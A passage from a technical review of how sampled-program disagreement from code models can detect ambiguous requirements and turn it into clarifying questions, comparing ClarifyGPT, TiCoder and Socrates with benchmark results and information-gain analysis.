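For single programs, a common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program comes with more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. On LiveCodeBench, He, Sharma and David found that incoherence scored between 0.53 and 0.69 across four models, while their measure of distance from the returned program scored between 0.81 and 0.84. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the four, the scores were 0.61 and 0.82. The size of this gap is surprising because their other measure, which scored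 0.79 to 0.83, is half of incoherence except for the penalties for crashes. Those penalties or the details of the comparison may explain much of the difference. *Code-MUE* (2026), which also compares programs by running them, reports 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini on the CodeNet benchmark. Comparing the programs' text scored only 0.38 there.

### How much disagreement does unclear text add?

If unclear requirements cause disagreement, making a clear requirement unclear should increase disagreement among the sampled programs. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Orchid that can be used to test this. They took 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one four times, adding a different type of ambiguity each time.

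- Lexical: a word has several meanings. In "strings that contain a given pattern", the pattern could be literal text or a regular expression, a notation in which a dot stands for any character. The pattern "a." finds nothing in "aa" under the first reading but matches it under the second.
- Syntactic: the grammar allows several structures. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the last word could refer to the sorted list or the original.
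- Semantic: a longer phrase has several meanings, as with "remove duplicates".
- Vagueness: a necessary detail is missing, as in the digit-product task that lost the word "odd".

Human reviewers spent over 246 hours checking all the rewritten texts for 328 of the tasks, half from each source. For these tasks, the table extends the earlier conflict rates (the share of sample pairs that differed in which tests they passed) to BigCodeBench and to five models from 2023 and 2024.

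| Model | HumanEval tasks, clear | HumanEval tasks, ambiguous | BigCodeBench tasks, clear | BigCodeBench tasks, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 24.0% | 38.6% | 50.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% | 16.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% | 22.8% | 31.4% |

Ambiguity raised disagreement in nine of the ten comparisons, often by a lot, but harder tasks could raise it just as much. DeepSeek-V3's samples conflicted about as often on clear BigCodeBench tasks (17.1%) as on ambiguous HumanEval tasks (17.5%). CodeLlama's samples conflicted about half the time on BigCodeBench whether or not the text was ambiguous, and it solved only 6% of the clear tasks. A fixed threshold for disagreement would therefore flag difficult tasks along with unclear ones.

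Yang and colleagues give a separate figure for only one type of ambiguity and one model. Lexical ambiguity raised Qwen-2.5-Coder's conflict rate on BigCodeBench from 16.9% to 21.5%, less than half the rise for the four types combined. Some of the increase may come from awkward wording. On HumanEval, the rewritten texts had 18% higher perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A strangely worded sentence might cause mistakes even if it has only one meaning.

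### Asking the model directly

When Yang and colleagues asked models whether a requirement was ambiguous, about half of the flagged texts were clear. That is no better than chance if every ambiguous text has one clear counterpart, because a model that flags everything will be right half the time. With equal numbers of each, we can also calculate how often a model flagged clear text. If it flagged a share $r$ of the ambiguous texts and a share $p$ of its flags were right, it flagged a share $r(1-p)/p$ of the clear ones. The second column below is calculated this way, and all the figures are for HumanEval tasks.

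| Model | Clear | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 79% | 69% | 68% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 97% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 78% | 71% | 65% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 82% | 88% | 81% | 85% | 94% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 29% | 39% | 29% | 30% | 29% |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 had some ability to notice missing details, but they flagged semantic ambiguity hardly more often than they flagged clear text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called nearly everything ambiguous and often couldn't locate the problem. On BigCodeBench tasks with syntactic ambiguity, it flagged 98% of the texts, but for 73% it didn't identify the ambiguous words. Results on larger sets of requirements have been similar. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Mahbub and colleagues in which 41% to 61% of the ambiguities, conflicts and inconsistencies that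 GPT-4 reported were real.

Models often write code without asking about missing requirements, even when they can ask. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one to three necessary details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench tasks and recorded the question that would recover each detail. At every turn, the model had to either ask one question or return a program. The tasks needed 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before answering reduced its average to 0.24. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) cited a finding that code models generated code without asking in over 63% of ambiguous cases.

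Asking more often didn't necessarily help. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions per task, more than necessary, but many were about the wrong thing. Fang and colleagues scored six models from 0 to 1 for asking the recorded questions early, and the scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.30. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, but when a task was missing a single detail, it asked about that detail only 30% of the time. Models were better at noticing a missing unit or number of decimal places than a missing rule for comparing items, such as how to break ties. The benchmark contains no tasks with complete requirements, so it measures missed questions but not needless ones.

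The two experiments used different models and texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the prompt probably has a large effect. Asking a model whether a text is ambiguous encourages it to report an ambiguity, while giving it the option to write code makes it easy to proceed without reporting one.

### How often would a flag be right?

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common ambiguity is. In an invented example, 20% of 1,000 requirements are ambiguous, and disagreement flags half of the ambiguous ones and 30% of the clear ones.

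| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Clear | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Only 100 of the 340 flagged requirements (about 29%) are ambiguous, so more than two-thirds of the questions would go to users whose requirements were clear. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a requirement is clear, since 100 of the 660 unflagged requirements (15%) are ambiguous, compared with 20% of all requirements.

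If half of the requirements were ambiguous, about 63% of the same method's flags would be correct. A benchmark with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous texts can therefore make a method look much better than it would be in use. In the original example, cutting false alarms from 30% to 5% would raise the share of correct flags from 29% to 71%, while catching every ambiguous requirement would raise it to only 45%. This is another reason to prefer comparison rules that ignore a single program that disagrees with the rest.

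The example flags 34% of requirements, which is realistic, since ClarifyGPT's check with GPT-4 flagged 33% of MBPP tasks. We can't tell from that figure how many of ClarifyGPT's flags were correct. False alarms can still be useful. If a clear requirement has one correct output per input, disagreement on valid inputs means that some of the samples are wrong, which is a good reason to test the code, but it would be a mistake to tell the user that the requirement is the problem.

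Disagreement can reveal real ambiguities in practical documents. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied a similar method to 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. A model translated each requirement into logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations were equivalent. The method flagged 12 requirements, or 19%. Two of the requirements gave different air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200. After automatic clarification, the method flagged none. This shows only that the new translations agreed, possibly on the wrong threshold for 200 mL/min.

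### Can the two causes be separated?

One way to separate ambiguity from the model's own uncertainty is to clarify the text in several ways and see whether the disagreement goes away. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, analyse methods that do this. A model writes several clarifications of the input and then answers each one. If $H(Y)$ is the entropy of all the answers and $H(Y \mid c)$ is the entropy that remains under clarification $c$, the part due to ambiguity is

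$$A = H(Y) - \text{average over } c \text{ of } H(Y \mid c).$$

Suppose half of the samples sort a list in ascending order and half in descending order, so that $H(Y) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If all the samples agree once the text specifies either order, the remaining entropy is zero and $A = 0.69 - 0 = 0.69$. In the coin example, the initial entropy is the same, but half the programs still take the shortcut after the text specifies what to do with an impossible amount. The remaining entropy is therefore still 0.69, and $A = 0.69 - 0.69 = 0$.

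This works only if the answers follow the clarifications faithfully. Nahum and colleagues prove that $A$ can be zero for an ambiguous input if the model gives the same answers under every interpretation, and can be above zero for an unambiguous input if two wordings of the same interpretation lead to different answers. Performance also depends on which model answers. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, using a smaller answering model from the same family with the same clarifications lowered the AUROC by up to 4.2 points on a 100-point scale.

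They scored these methods against the ambiguity labels in three benchmarks. The closest to programming is AMBROSIA, in which a model translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B, disagreement among the answers scored between 54 and 59, where 50 is chance. Asking the models directly scored between 57 and 61. Having the model group the clarifications by meaning, and ignoring the answers, scored highest, between 61 and 64.

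Nahum and colleagues suggest that disagreement did poorly on AMBROSIA because one interpretation can be written as several valid SQL queries. If so, running the programs and comparing their outputs should work better, since this ignores differences in how the programs are written. On AmbigQA, where answers are usually short facts, disagreement did about as well as comparing the clarifications, and both scored about 72 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running the programs would not remove errors like the coin shortcut, however. It also would not help when a model misses an interpretation while writing the clarifications, because the model will not produce programs for that interpretation.

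## How is a disagreement turned into a question that a user can answer?

When sampled programs disagree, their outputs differ on at least one input, and the simplest question to ask the user is what the output should be for that input. This idea is older than language models and comes from programming by example, in which a user gives a few inputs with their desired outputs, and software called a synthesiser searches for programs that fit them.

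### Questions in programming by example

A few examples usually fit many programs. If a user turns "Jane Smith" into "Smith", the intended program might take the second word or the last word. The name "Mary Ann Jones" distinguishes the two, because one program returns "Ann" and the other "Jones".

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) uses distinguishing inputs to choose between programs. Its synthesiser finds two programs that fit the examples so far, and an input on which their outputs differ. The correct output for that input rules out at least one of them.

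Five years later, Mayer, Soares and colleagues turned this into a conversation with the user in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*. Their tool extracts data from documents, and as many as $10^{30}$ programs can fit a few highlighted examples. The tool takes the program it ranks highest, makes ten variants by swapping parts of it for likely alternatives, and runs them on the user's document. It then asks the user about the first place where the results differ. When the task was to extract authors from a bibliography, for instance, the user had to choose between "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" and nothing. The tool adds the choice as a new example and searches again.

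The inputs come from the user's own document, so the tool never asks about a case that can't occur, as ClarifyGPT might with its mutated inputs. In a study with 29 participants, the questions reduced errors without lengthening the task. The tool tries only ten variants, so the intended result may be missing from the options. In that case, the user can highlight it by hand.

These synthesisers work in small languages designed for one kind of task. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, point out that languages like Python lack the reasoning tools that would compute distinguishing inputs automatically, and that people who describe a program in words don't usually add examples. Their method and ClarifyGPT therefore rely on a language model to write the programs and the material for the questions. For the request to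 remove duplicates from a list, the main forms of question might look like this:

| Form | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Prose (ClarifyGPT) | Should the result keep one copy of a repeated number, or none? |
| Test (TiCoder) | Should [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] give [1, 3, 4]? |
| Multiple choice (Socrates) | If a number appears more than once, the result should contain (a) one copy of it, (b) no copies of it. |

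### ClarifyGPT's prose questions

ClarifyGPT gives the model the requirement, one program from each behaviour cluster, and three worked examples, each with a requirement, some conflicting programs and suitable questions. The prompt instructs the model to work out how the programs differ and what in the requirement could explain the difference, and then to write questions. ClarifyGPT adds the questions and the user's answers to the end of the requirement, and the model writes a new program from the longer text. ClarifyGPT produced an average of 2.85 questions per task for the 140 MBPP tasks that Mu and colleagues flagged with GPT-4.

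The user's answer to a prose question can settle a general rule, such as what to do with repeated numbers in any list. Because the model writes a new program after the answer, that program can also behave in ways that none of the original samples did. If every sample sorts in ascending order and the user mentions in passing wanting descending order, the new program can do so.

Nothing in this method checks whether a question concerns a real difference between the programs. The model has to find the differences by reading code, and it may ask about something on which all the programs agree. The prompt also contains one program per cluster, whatever the cluster's size, so a single buggy sample counts as much as nine samples that agree. The model may then invent an ambiguity to explain the bug.

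Jia and colleagues describe a case where this went badly. An automated version of ClarifyGPT asked five questions about the earlier requirement to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", for which 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs were correct. Four of the questions were redundant because their answers didn't correspond to different readings. The fifth was about how the two operations depend on each other, which was the real ambiguity, but the answer was inconclusive. With all five answers added to the requirement, none of the new programs were correct.

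In this version, the model answered its own questions using the example in the requirement. A person might well have given a clear answer to the fifth question. Jia and colleagues also chose the case to motivate their method, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, it fits with Fang and colleagues' finding that few of ClarifyGPT's questions matched the ones their annotators recorded.

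### TiCoder's tests

TiCoder, a tool by Lahiri and colleagues, shows the user a test instead of a prose question. A test consists of an input and a proposed output, and the user says whether the output is right. The procedure has five steps.

1. The model writes programs and tests. With Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, TiCoder used 100 programs and 50 tests per task.
2. TiCoder runs the programs on the tests' inputs and adds new tests with the outputs that the programs actually gave. If any of the programs is correct, there will then be tests with the correct output, even if the model's own tests were all wrong.
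3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they split the programs, and shows the user the best one.
4. The user answers yes, no or undefined.
5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. It then ranks the remaining tests again and repeats the process, up to a set number of questions.

The user can answer "undefined" for inputs that the function was never meant to handle, such as −4 for a square root function that returns only real numbers. TiCoder then keeps all the programs, so the only harm from an invalid input is a wasted question.

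If $G^+$ is the set of remaining programs that pass a test and $G^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

$$s = \frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}$$

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the programs pass or all fail. Lahiri and colleagues illustrate this with an MBPP task to check whether a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The text doesn't specify how many sequences there may be, and the benchmark's author wanted exactly two. Suppose the model has written three programs and three tests, each expecting the result True:

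| Input | Program A (accepts capitals at the start and extra sequences) | Program B (accepts extra sequences) | Program C (intended) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string that starts with a capital | pass | fail | fail | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb_cc" | pass | pass | fail | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" | pass | pass | pass | 0 |

The first two tests have the same score, and the user would reject both. But rejecting the first removes only program A, while rejecting the second removes A and B and leaves the intended program. TiCoder can't determine which test is better without the user's answer. When it has several programs left to offer, it ranks them by the number of tests they pass. Program A would rank first before the user has answered anything, because two of the model's tests were wrong in the same way as the program.

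To see how much the ranking matters, Lahiri and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of test. They used a reference solution to simulate the user's answers. After five questions, pass@1 with Codex was 86% on MBPP with the ranking and 72% without it. On HumanEval, the figures were 84% and 58%. A random test often fails to separate the remaining programs, so the user's answer doesn't help choose among them.

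The score ignores programs that crash on the input, because Lahiri and colleagues expect users will usually call such a test undefined. This can hide a real ambiguity. Suppose five of ten programs return −1 for a string without digits and the other five raise an error. For the test that expects −1, five programs pass and none count as failing, so the score is 0, even though the user's answer would halve the number of candidates.

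A rejected test shows only that one output is wrong. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues therefore added a version in which the user can also supply the correct output, and tried both versions with 15 programmers. The correct output adds no information if a function returns only true or false, because rejecting one value implies the other. It can rule out many more programs than a rejection does when the function returns a list, but the user has to work out what that output is.

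Unlike prose, tests let TiCoder apply the user's answer mechanically, and the approved tests can also be used to check later changes to the code. However, each test settles the output for only one input. TiCoder also never writes new programs after an answer, so if none of the original samples follows the intended reading, it can at best discard them all.

### Multiple-choice questions

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool whose questions each cover a whole class of inputs. A question describes a situation and offers a few possible behaviours. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the result contain one row per user, one per user and date, or all the original rows?

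In one example, three candidate programs each add to a table a column containing the sum of its first two columns. The first program keeps every row, the second first removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and the third first removes rows with a zero there. Socrates searches for a table on which all three behave differently, and finds one with two rows whose first entries are −1 and 0. It then asks the user whether the result should have both rows, only the row with 0, or only the row with −1.

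To find such a situation, Socrates computes conditions on the input that guarantee different outputs for each pair of programs. A solver combines these conditions into one description that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for length. Socrates then groups the programs by what they do in that situation and merges the groups into at most four options of similar size. For each option, it finds the shortest condition that is true of all the programs in that option and no others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, translates the result into ordinary language. After each answer, Socrates discards the programs that don't fit and repeats the process until the remaining programs are equivalent.

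Across 157 tasks involving tables, JSON files (a common format for structured data) and images, Socrates always found the intended program. Earlier tools that asked users for the output on particular inputs found it in 76% to 86% of cases. For table tasks, Socrates needed an average of 4.4 questions. In these experiments, a simulated user always answered correctly, and the candidates always included the intended program, which isn't guaranteed when they are sampled from a language model.

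Barnaby and colleagues also had 18 computer science students answer both kinds of question. They answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 64.1% of those that asked them to produce an output. Most of the difference came from images and JSON. The gap was smaller for tables (93.8% and 86.7%), although the multiple-choice questions were still faster to answer, at 61 seconds on average instead of 99. The study doesn't show that multiple choice is better than a yes-or-no test like TiCoder's, because producing an output is harder than judging a proposed one.

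The method also depends on a solver that can analyse the programs, which is practical for the small languages in these experiments but much harder for ordinary Python. The options cover all the candidate programs, but they may not include the result the user wants. If the user wanted to remove rows with negative numbers or zeros, the correct result in the example would have no rows, and none of the three options would match it.

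### Why an even split is the most informative

TiCoder and Socrates both prefer questions that divide the programs evenly. The reason comes from information theory. Suppose there are $N$ candidate programs, each equally likely to be the one the user wants. The uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits, is $\log_2 N$. If answer $a$ is consistent with $n_a$ of the programs, then the probability of that answer is $p_a = n_a/N$, and the remaining uncertainty after hearing it is $\log_2 n_a$. The expected *information gain* of the question is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it:

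$$\text{gain} = \log_2 N - \sum_a p_a \log_2 n_a = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

The second step uses $\log_2 n_a = \log_2 N + \log_2 p_a$ and the fact that the probabilities sum to one. The gain is therefore the entropy of the answer, so a question is more informative when its answer is harder to predict.

For a yes-or-no question with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the derivative of the gain is $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$. This is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when $p$ is above one half, so the gain is highest at one half. With $k$ possible answers, the gain reaches its maximum of $\log_2 k$ when all the answers are equally likely, by a similar argument.

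The table compares three questions about ten programs. The last column is Socrates' measure, the share of programs that the question removes in the worst case.

| Split | Information gain | Programs left on average | Removed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 1 | 0.47 bits | 8.2 | 10% |
| 5 / 5 | 1 bit | 5.0 | 50% |
| 4 / 3 / 3 | 1.57 bits | 3.4 | 60% |

The last row could be an open question, such as "What should the output be for this input?", to which the programs give three different answers. This is the most informative of the three questions, but the user has to work out the output instead of checking one. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that the most informative question possible would list every candidate program and ask which is right, but the user would then have to study all of them.

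For yes-or-no questions, TiCoder's score and Socrates' measure rank questions in the same order as information gain. With more than two possible answers, the rankings can differ. A question that splits ten programs 6/1/1/1/1 gains 1.77 bits on average but may leave six programs, while one that splits them 5/5 gains 1 bit and always leaves five. Information gain therefore ranks the first question higher, but Socrates' measure ranks the second higher because it is based on the worst case.

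In *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) showed that finding the best question is hard in general for programming by example, and used a greedy method guided by information theory.

All these calculations assume that each sampled program is equally likely to be what the user wants. A question that separates a 9/1 split yields only 0.47 bits on average because the model generated one reading nine times out of ten. If users were equally likely to want either reading, the same question would yield one bit. Kobalczyk and colleagues found signs of this problem in a game where GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to guess an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They scored its guesses from 0 to 10, according to how highly it ranked the right animal. After ten questions, the score was 6.2 when the method treated all candidate animals as equally likely, and 4.1 when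 it weighted them by the model's own probabilities. Equal weighting for programs would mean counting each behaviour cluster once, whatever its size, but a single buggy sample would then count as much as the most common reading.

### Does choosing questions this way help?

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on 48 HumanEval tasks, leaving out those that the models nearly always solved without help. In the baseline, the model wrote a question directly. In the alternative, it wrote five possible questions and several programs, and the method ran the programs to find the question with the highest information gain. Yes-or-no questions gave a test to accept or reject, and open questions asked for the output on a given input. A reference program answered four questions per task, and each answer became a test that later programs had to pass. They repeated the experiment on 47 tasks from APPS, a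 harder benchmark. The table shows how many of the programs written after the fourth answer passed the hidden tests.

| Model and benchmark | Before any question | Yes-or-no: direct | Yes-or-no: highest gain | Open: direct | Open: highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HumanEval | 44–47% | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, HumanEval | 70–71% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
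| GPT-3.5 Turbo, APPS | 31–33% | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, APPS | 35–36% | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

One yes-or-no question chosen for its information gain raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval to 66.8%, about the same as the 65.2% it reached with two questions that the model wrote directly.

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the advantage is smaller for more capable models. This is true on HumanEval, where the gap for yes-or-no questions fell from 14.8 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.9 with GPT-4o mini, which is about the size of the standard errors. But on APPS, the gap grew from 8.9 points to 12.4, and it also grew for open questions. The gap may have shrunk on HumanEval because GPT-4o mini already solved about 70% of the tasks before any question was asked, which left less room for a better question to help. Both models are old now, and the results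 don't show whether current models would choose good questions unaided.

A correct input and output can also help a model with a task that was clear but difficult, so the improvement isn't only due to resolving ambiguity. In the earlier coin example, asking for the right number of coins has a gain of one bit, and the answer removes the programs that take the shortcut.

### What information gain leaves out

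Information gain does not measure how much the user cares about the answer. Suppose nine of ten programs sort a list in ascending order and one in descending order. For an empty list, five return an empty list and five return `None`. The question about empty lists has a gain of 1 bit and the question about sort order only 0.47, so the system asks about empty lists first, even if the user cares more about sort order. The answer removes five programs, and the only one that sorts in descending order may be among them. The remaining programs would then all sort in ascending order, so the system would never ask about sort order, even if the user wants descending order.

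Drawing new programs after each answer reduces this risk, because some of them may sort in descending order again. Another remedy is to give more weight to differences that appear on many inputs, as incoherence does. That would favour the question about sort order but neglect rare cases.

The calculation also assumes that the user answers correctly. If users answer an evenly split yes-or-no question correctly nine times out of ten, the information gained drops from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. Discarding every program that conflicts with an answer is then risky, because a wrong answer removes the intended program. After four questions, the intended program would remain only about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$).

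The gain depends entirely on the sampled programs. If they all agree, every question has a single predicted answer with probability 1, and the gain is $-1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$. In the earlier "repeating" connections example, all 20 programs kept one copy of each. Asking whether to keep a copy would have exposed the mistake, but the calculated gain of that question was zero, the same as for an irrelevant question. ClarifyGPT would not have asked anything. TiCoder doesn't check for disagreement before it shows a test, so it might have shown the user the wrong output, but its ranking would not have favored that test over any other.

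## How much do the answers improve the code?

In 2023, Mu and colleagues had ten people answer ClarifyGPT's questions about the 140 of 427 MBPP tasks it had flagged using GPT-4, with an average of 2.85 questions per task. The participants were five graduate students, two senior researchers and three industry developers, all with at least three years of Python experience. Three people answered for each task, and the scores are averaged over their answers. Over all 427 tasks, GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. On MBPP-ET, which has the same tasks but about 100 tests for each instead of three, it rose from 51.52% to 60.19%.

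A rise of 9.84 points on 427 tasks means about 42 more tasks solved. If the whole rise came from the 140 flagged tasks, pass@1 on those tasks rose by about 30 points. The ten people answered about 400 different questions, or nine to ten for each additional task solved.

Experiments with people are expensive, so Mu and colleagues also simulated users with a language model that reads the benchmark's tests before answering the questions. They compared ClarifyGPT with three alternatives: giving the model the plain requirement, asking it to reason step by step first, and using GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks questions about every requirement. The table shows pass@1.

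| Model and method | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain requirement | 64.6% | 57.3% | 65.6% | 46.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step reasoning | 68.7% | 60.4% | 66.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-Engineer | 66.3% | 59.8% | 69.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ClarifyGPT | 74.4% | 64.8% | 74.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4, plain requirement | 78.9% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 51.5% |
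| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 80.1% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4, GPT-Engineer | 79.3% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4, ClarifyGPT, simulated user | 87.8% | 78.1% | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4, ClarifyGPT, people | – | – | 80.8% | 60.2% |

With simulated answers, GPT-4's average over four scores rose from 68.02% to 75.75%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 58.55% to 67.22%. The four scores come from two sets of tasks, each graded with a short and a long set of tests, so they aren't independent.

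### Did the answers help, or the tests?

The ten participants hadn't written the requirements and had no preferences about the programs, so their questionnaires included the tests, from which they could work out what each program should do. The simulated user also had the tests. If ClarifyGPT asks whether to keep one copy of a repeated number, someone who has seen the tests can reply "none, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4]", which puts a test in the prompt.

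Mu and colleagues conclude that the simulated user is a good substitute for people because the two produced similar scores. But both had read the tests, so the similarity can't show how ClarifyGPT would do with a user who hadn't.

The results on MBPP-ET suggest that the participants' answers conveyed some general rules as well as individual test cases. Most of MBPP-ET's tests were probably not in the questionnaires, yet the gain with human answers only fell from 9.8 points to 8.7. But the participants may have learned those rules from the tests they saw, in which case a user who had those tests could paste them into the prompt instead.

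Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-32k, another version of GPT-4. Adding one test per task to the prompt, without asking any questions, raised pass@1 on the 427 MBPP tasks from 67.1% to 78.3%. Adding all the tests raised it to 80.9%. On HumanEval, pass@1 rose from 60.7% to 65.3% with one test and to 70.4% with all of them. These scores are inflated because the tests in the prompt were among those used for scoring. The settings also differed from Mu and colleagues', and every task received tests, not just 140. Even so, the gain on MBPP was at least as large as ClarifyGPT's.

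MBPP and HumanEval weren't designed to be ambiguous, so information from the tests may simply have helped with tasks that were clear but difficult. Disagreement among the sampled programs is a sign of errors, so the flagged tasks were also those where any extra information could help most.

One could test whether ClarifyGPT asks at the right time by having people answer the same sort of questions about 140 randomly chosen tasks and comparing the gains with those on the flagged tasks. If the flagged tasks gain more, disagreement is a good guide to where a question will be useful. That wouldn't show that ambiguity was the reason, so one would also add the tests to the flagged tasks' prompts without asking anything. If this helped as much as the questions and answers did, the benefit came from the information in the tests.

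GPT-Engineer is the closest thing to such a control in the original experiment. It asked questions about every task, including the ones ClarifyGPT flagged, and Mu and colleagues say that all the baselines used the same setup. If access to the tests were enough, GPT-Engineer should have done about as well as ClarifyGPT. With GPT-4, it gained 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.7 for ClarifyGPT, so the questions and their timing may well matter.

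However, the two tools differ in how they write questions as well as when they ask them. GPT-Engineer doesn't compare programs first, and some of its questions are poor. For the request to sort a list, it asked five questions, including one about the preferred programming language, although the function heading was already in Python. In another case, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved a task with a clear requirement unaided, but wrote an incorrect program after GPT-Engineer asked three uninformative questions. A better baseline would use ClarifyGPT's own prompt to write questions for every task.

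ClarifyGPT's prompts also contain up to three worked examples, which Mu and colleagues made from the first three problems of each benchmark. Without them, ClarifyGPT averaged 68.6% with GPT-4 and 59.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, barely above the scores for the plain requirement and below those for GPT-Engineer. With one example, the averages were 72.1% and 64.1%. The examples affect several steps, including the questions, the simulated answers and the final program, so it is hard to say which step needed them. But deciding when to ask can't have improved the code much by itself.

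### What happens without the hidden tests?

Jia and colleagues built an automated version of ClarifyGPT that works without the hidden tests, since the model answers its own questions from the examples in the requirement. They also tried direct prompting, where the model decides whether a requirement is ambiguous and, if so, rewrites it to state the most likely reading. Neither method involves a person answering questions. The table shows pass@1 for three models from 2024.

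| Model and benchmark | Original text | ClarifyGPT, answers from examples | Direct prompting | Share rewritten by direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval+ | 87.80% | 89.04% | 84.76% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MBPP+ | 79.37% | 79.90% | 79.10% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval+ | 84.39% | 85.16% | 83.26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, MBPP+ | 79.16% | 79.21% | 76.11% | 37% |
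| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 82.02% | 82.34% | 80.05% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 78.23% | 77.60% | 76.03% | 83% |

ClarifyGPT's average gain over leaving the requirement unchanged shrank to about 0.4 points. Direct prompting, a simpler method that lets the model rewrite whatever it considers ambiguous, lowered the score in all six cases, by up to three points.

With GPT-4o on MBPP+, ClarifyGPT changed 114 requirements, and pass@1 on them fell from 55.5% to 53.4%. Since the starting score was so low, a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the result. The changes also made the requirements 577% longer. Jia and colleagues blame irrelevant questions, whose answers add redundant detail to the requirement.

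The answers did make the programs more alike. Semantic entropy fell by about half or more in every case, including the one where pass@1 fell. But the share of tasks with at least one correct sampled program also fell in all six cases, for example from 84.9% to 80.7% for GPT-4o on MBPP+. On some tasks, the answers seem to have removed the few correct programs and left wrong ones that agree with each other. Checking that the programs no longer disagree is therefore a poor way to tell whether a clarification worked.

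These results probably underestimate how much a real user could contribute, and the original results probably overestimate it. Jia and colleagues' model had no information beyond the prompt, whereas a person who knows what they want can supply a missing detail, even if they have never written a test.

Fang and colleagues ran newer models on the incomplete tasks of ClarifyCodeBench, with and without ClarifyGPT. The models could ask questions in both setups. ClarifyGPT raised GPT-5.5's pass@1 from 62.5% to 64.0% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.1% to 53.4%. These differences are small, but each model scored higher in the setup that asked more of the recorded questions. GPT-5.5 asked 29% of them with ClarifyGPT and 15% without it, while Gemini asked 18% with it and 32% without it.

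### TiCoder's study with programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues ran a different kind of experiment on TiCoder, which asks users to judge tests. They gave 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities, three MBPP tasks each. Each task came with five programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had made. The programmers had to decide which program, if any, was correct.

For one task, they saw all five programs and no tests. For another, they first answered yes or no to two proposed tests, and for the third, they supplied the outputs for two inputs. The order of the methods, and which task each was used for, varied from person to person.

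| | No tests | Yes-or-no tests | Outputs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
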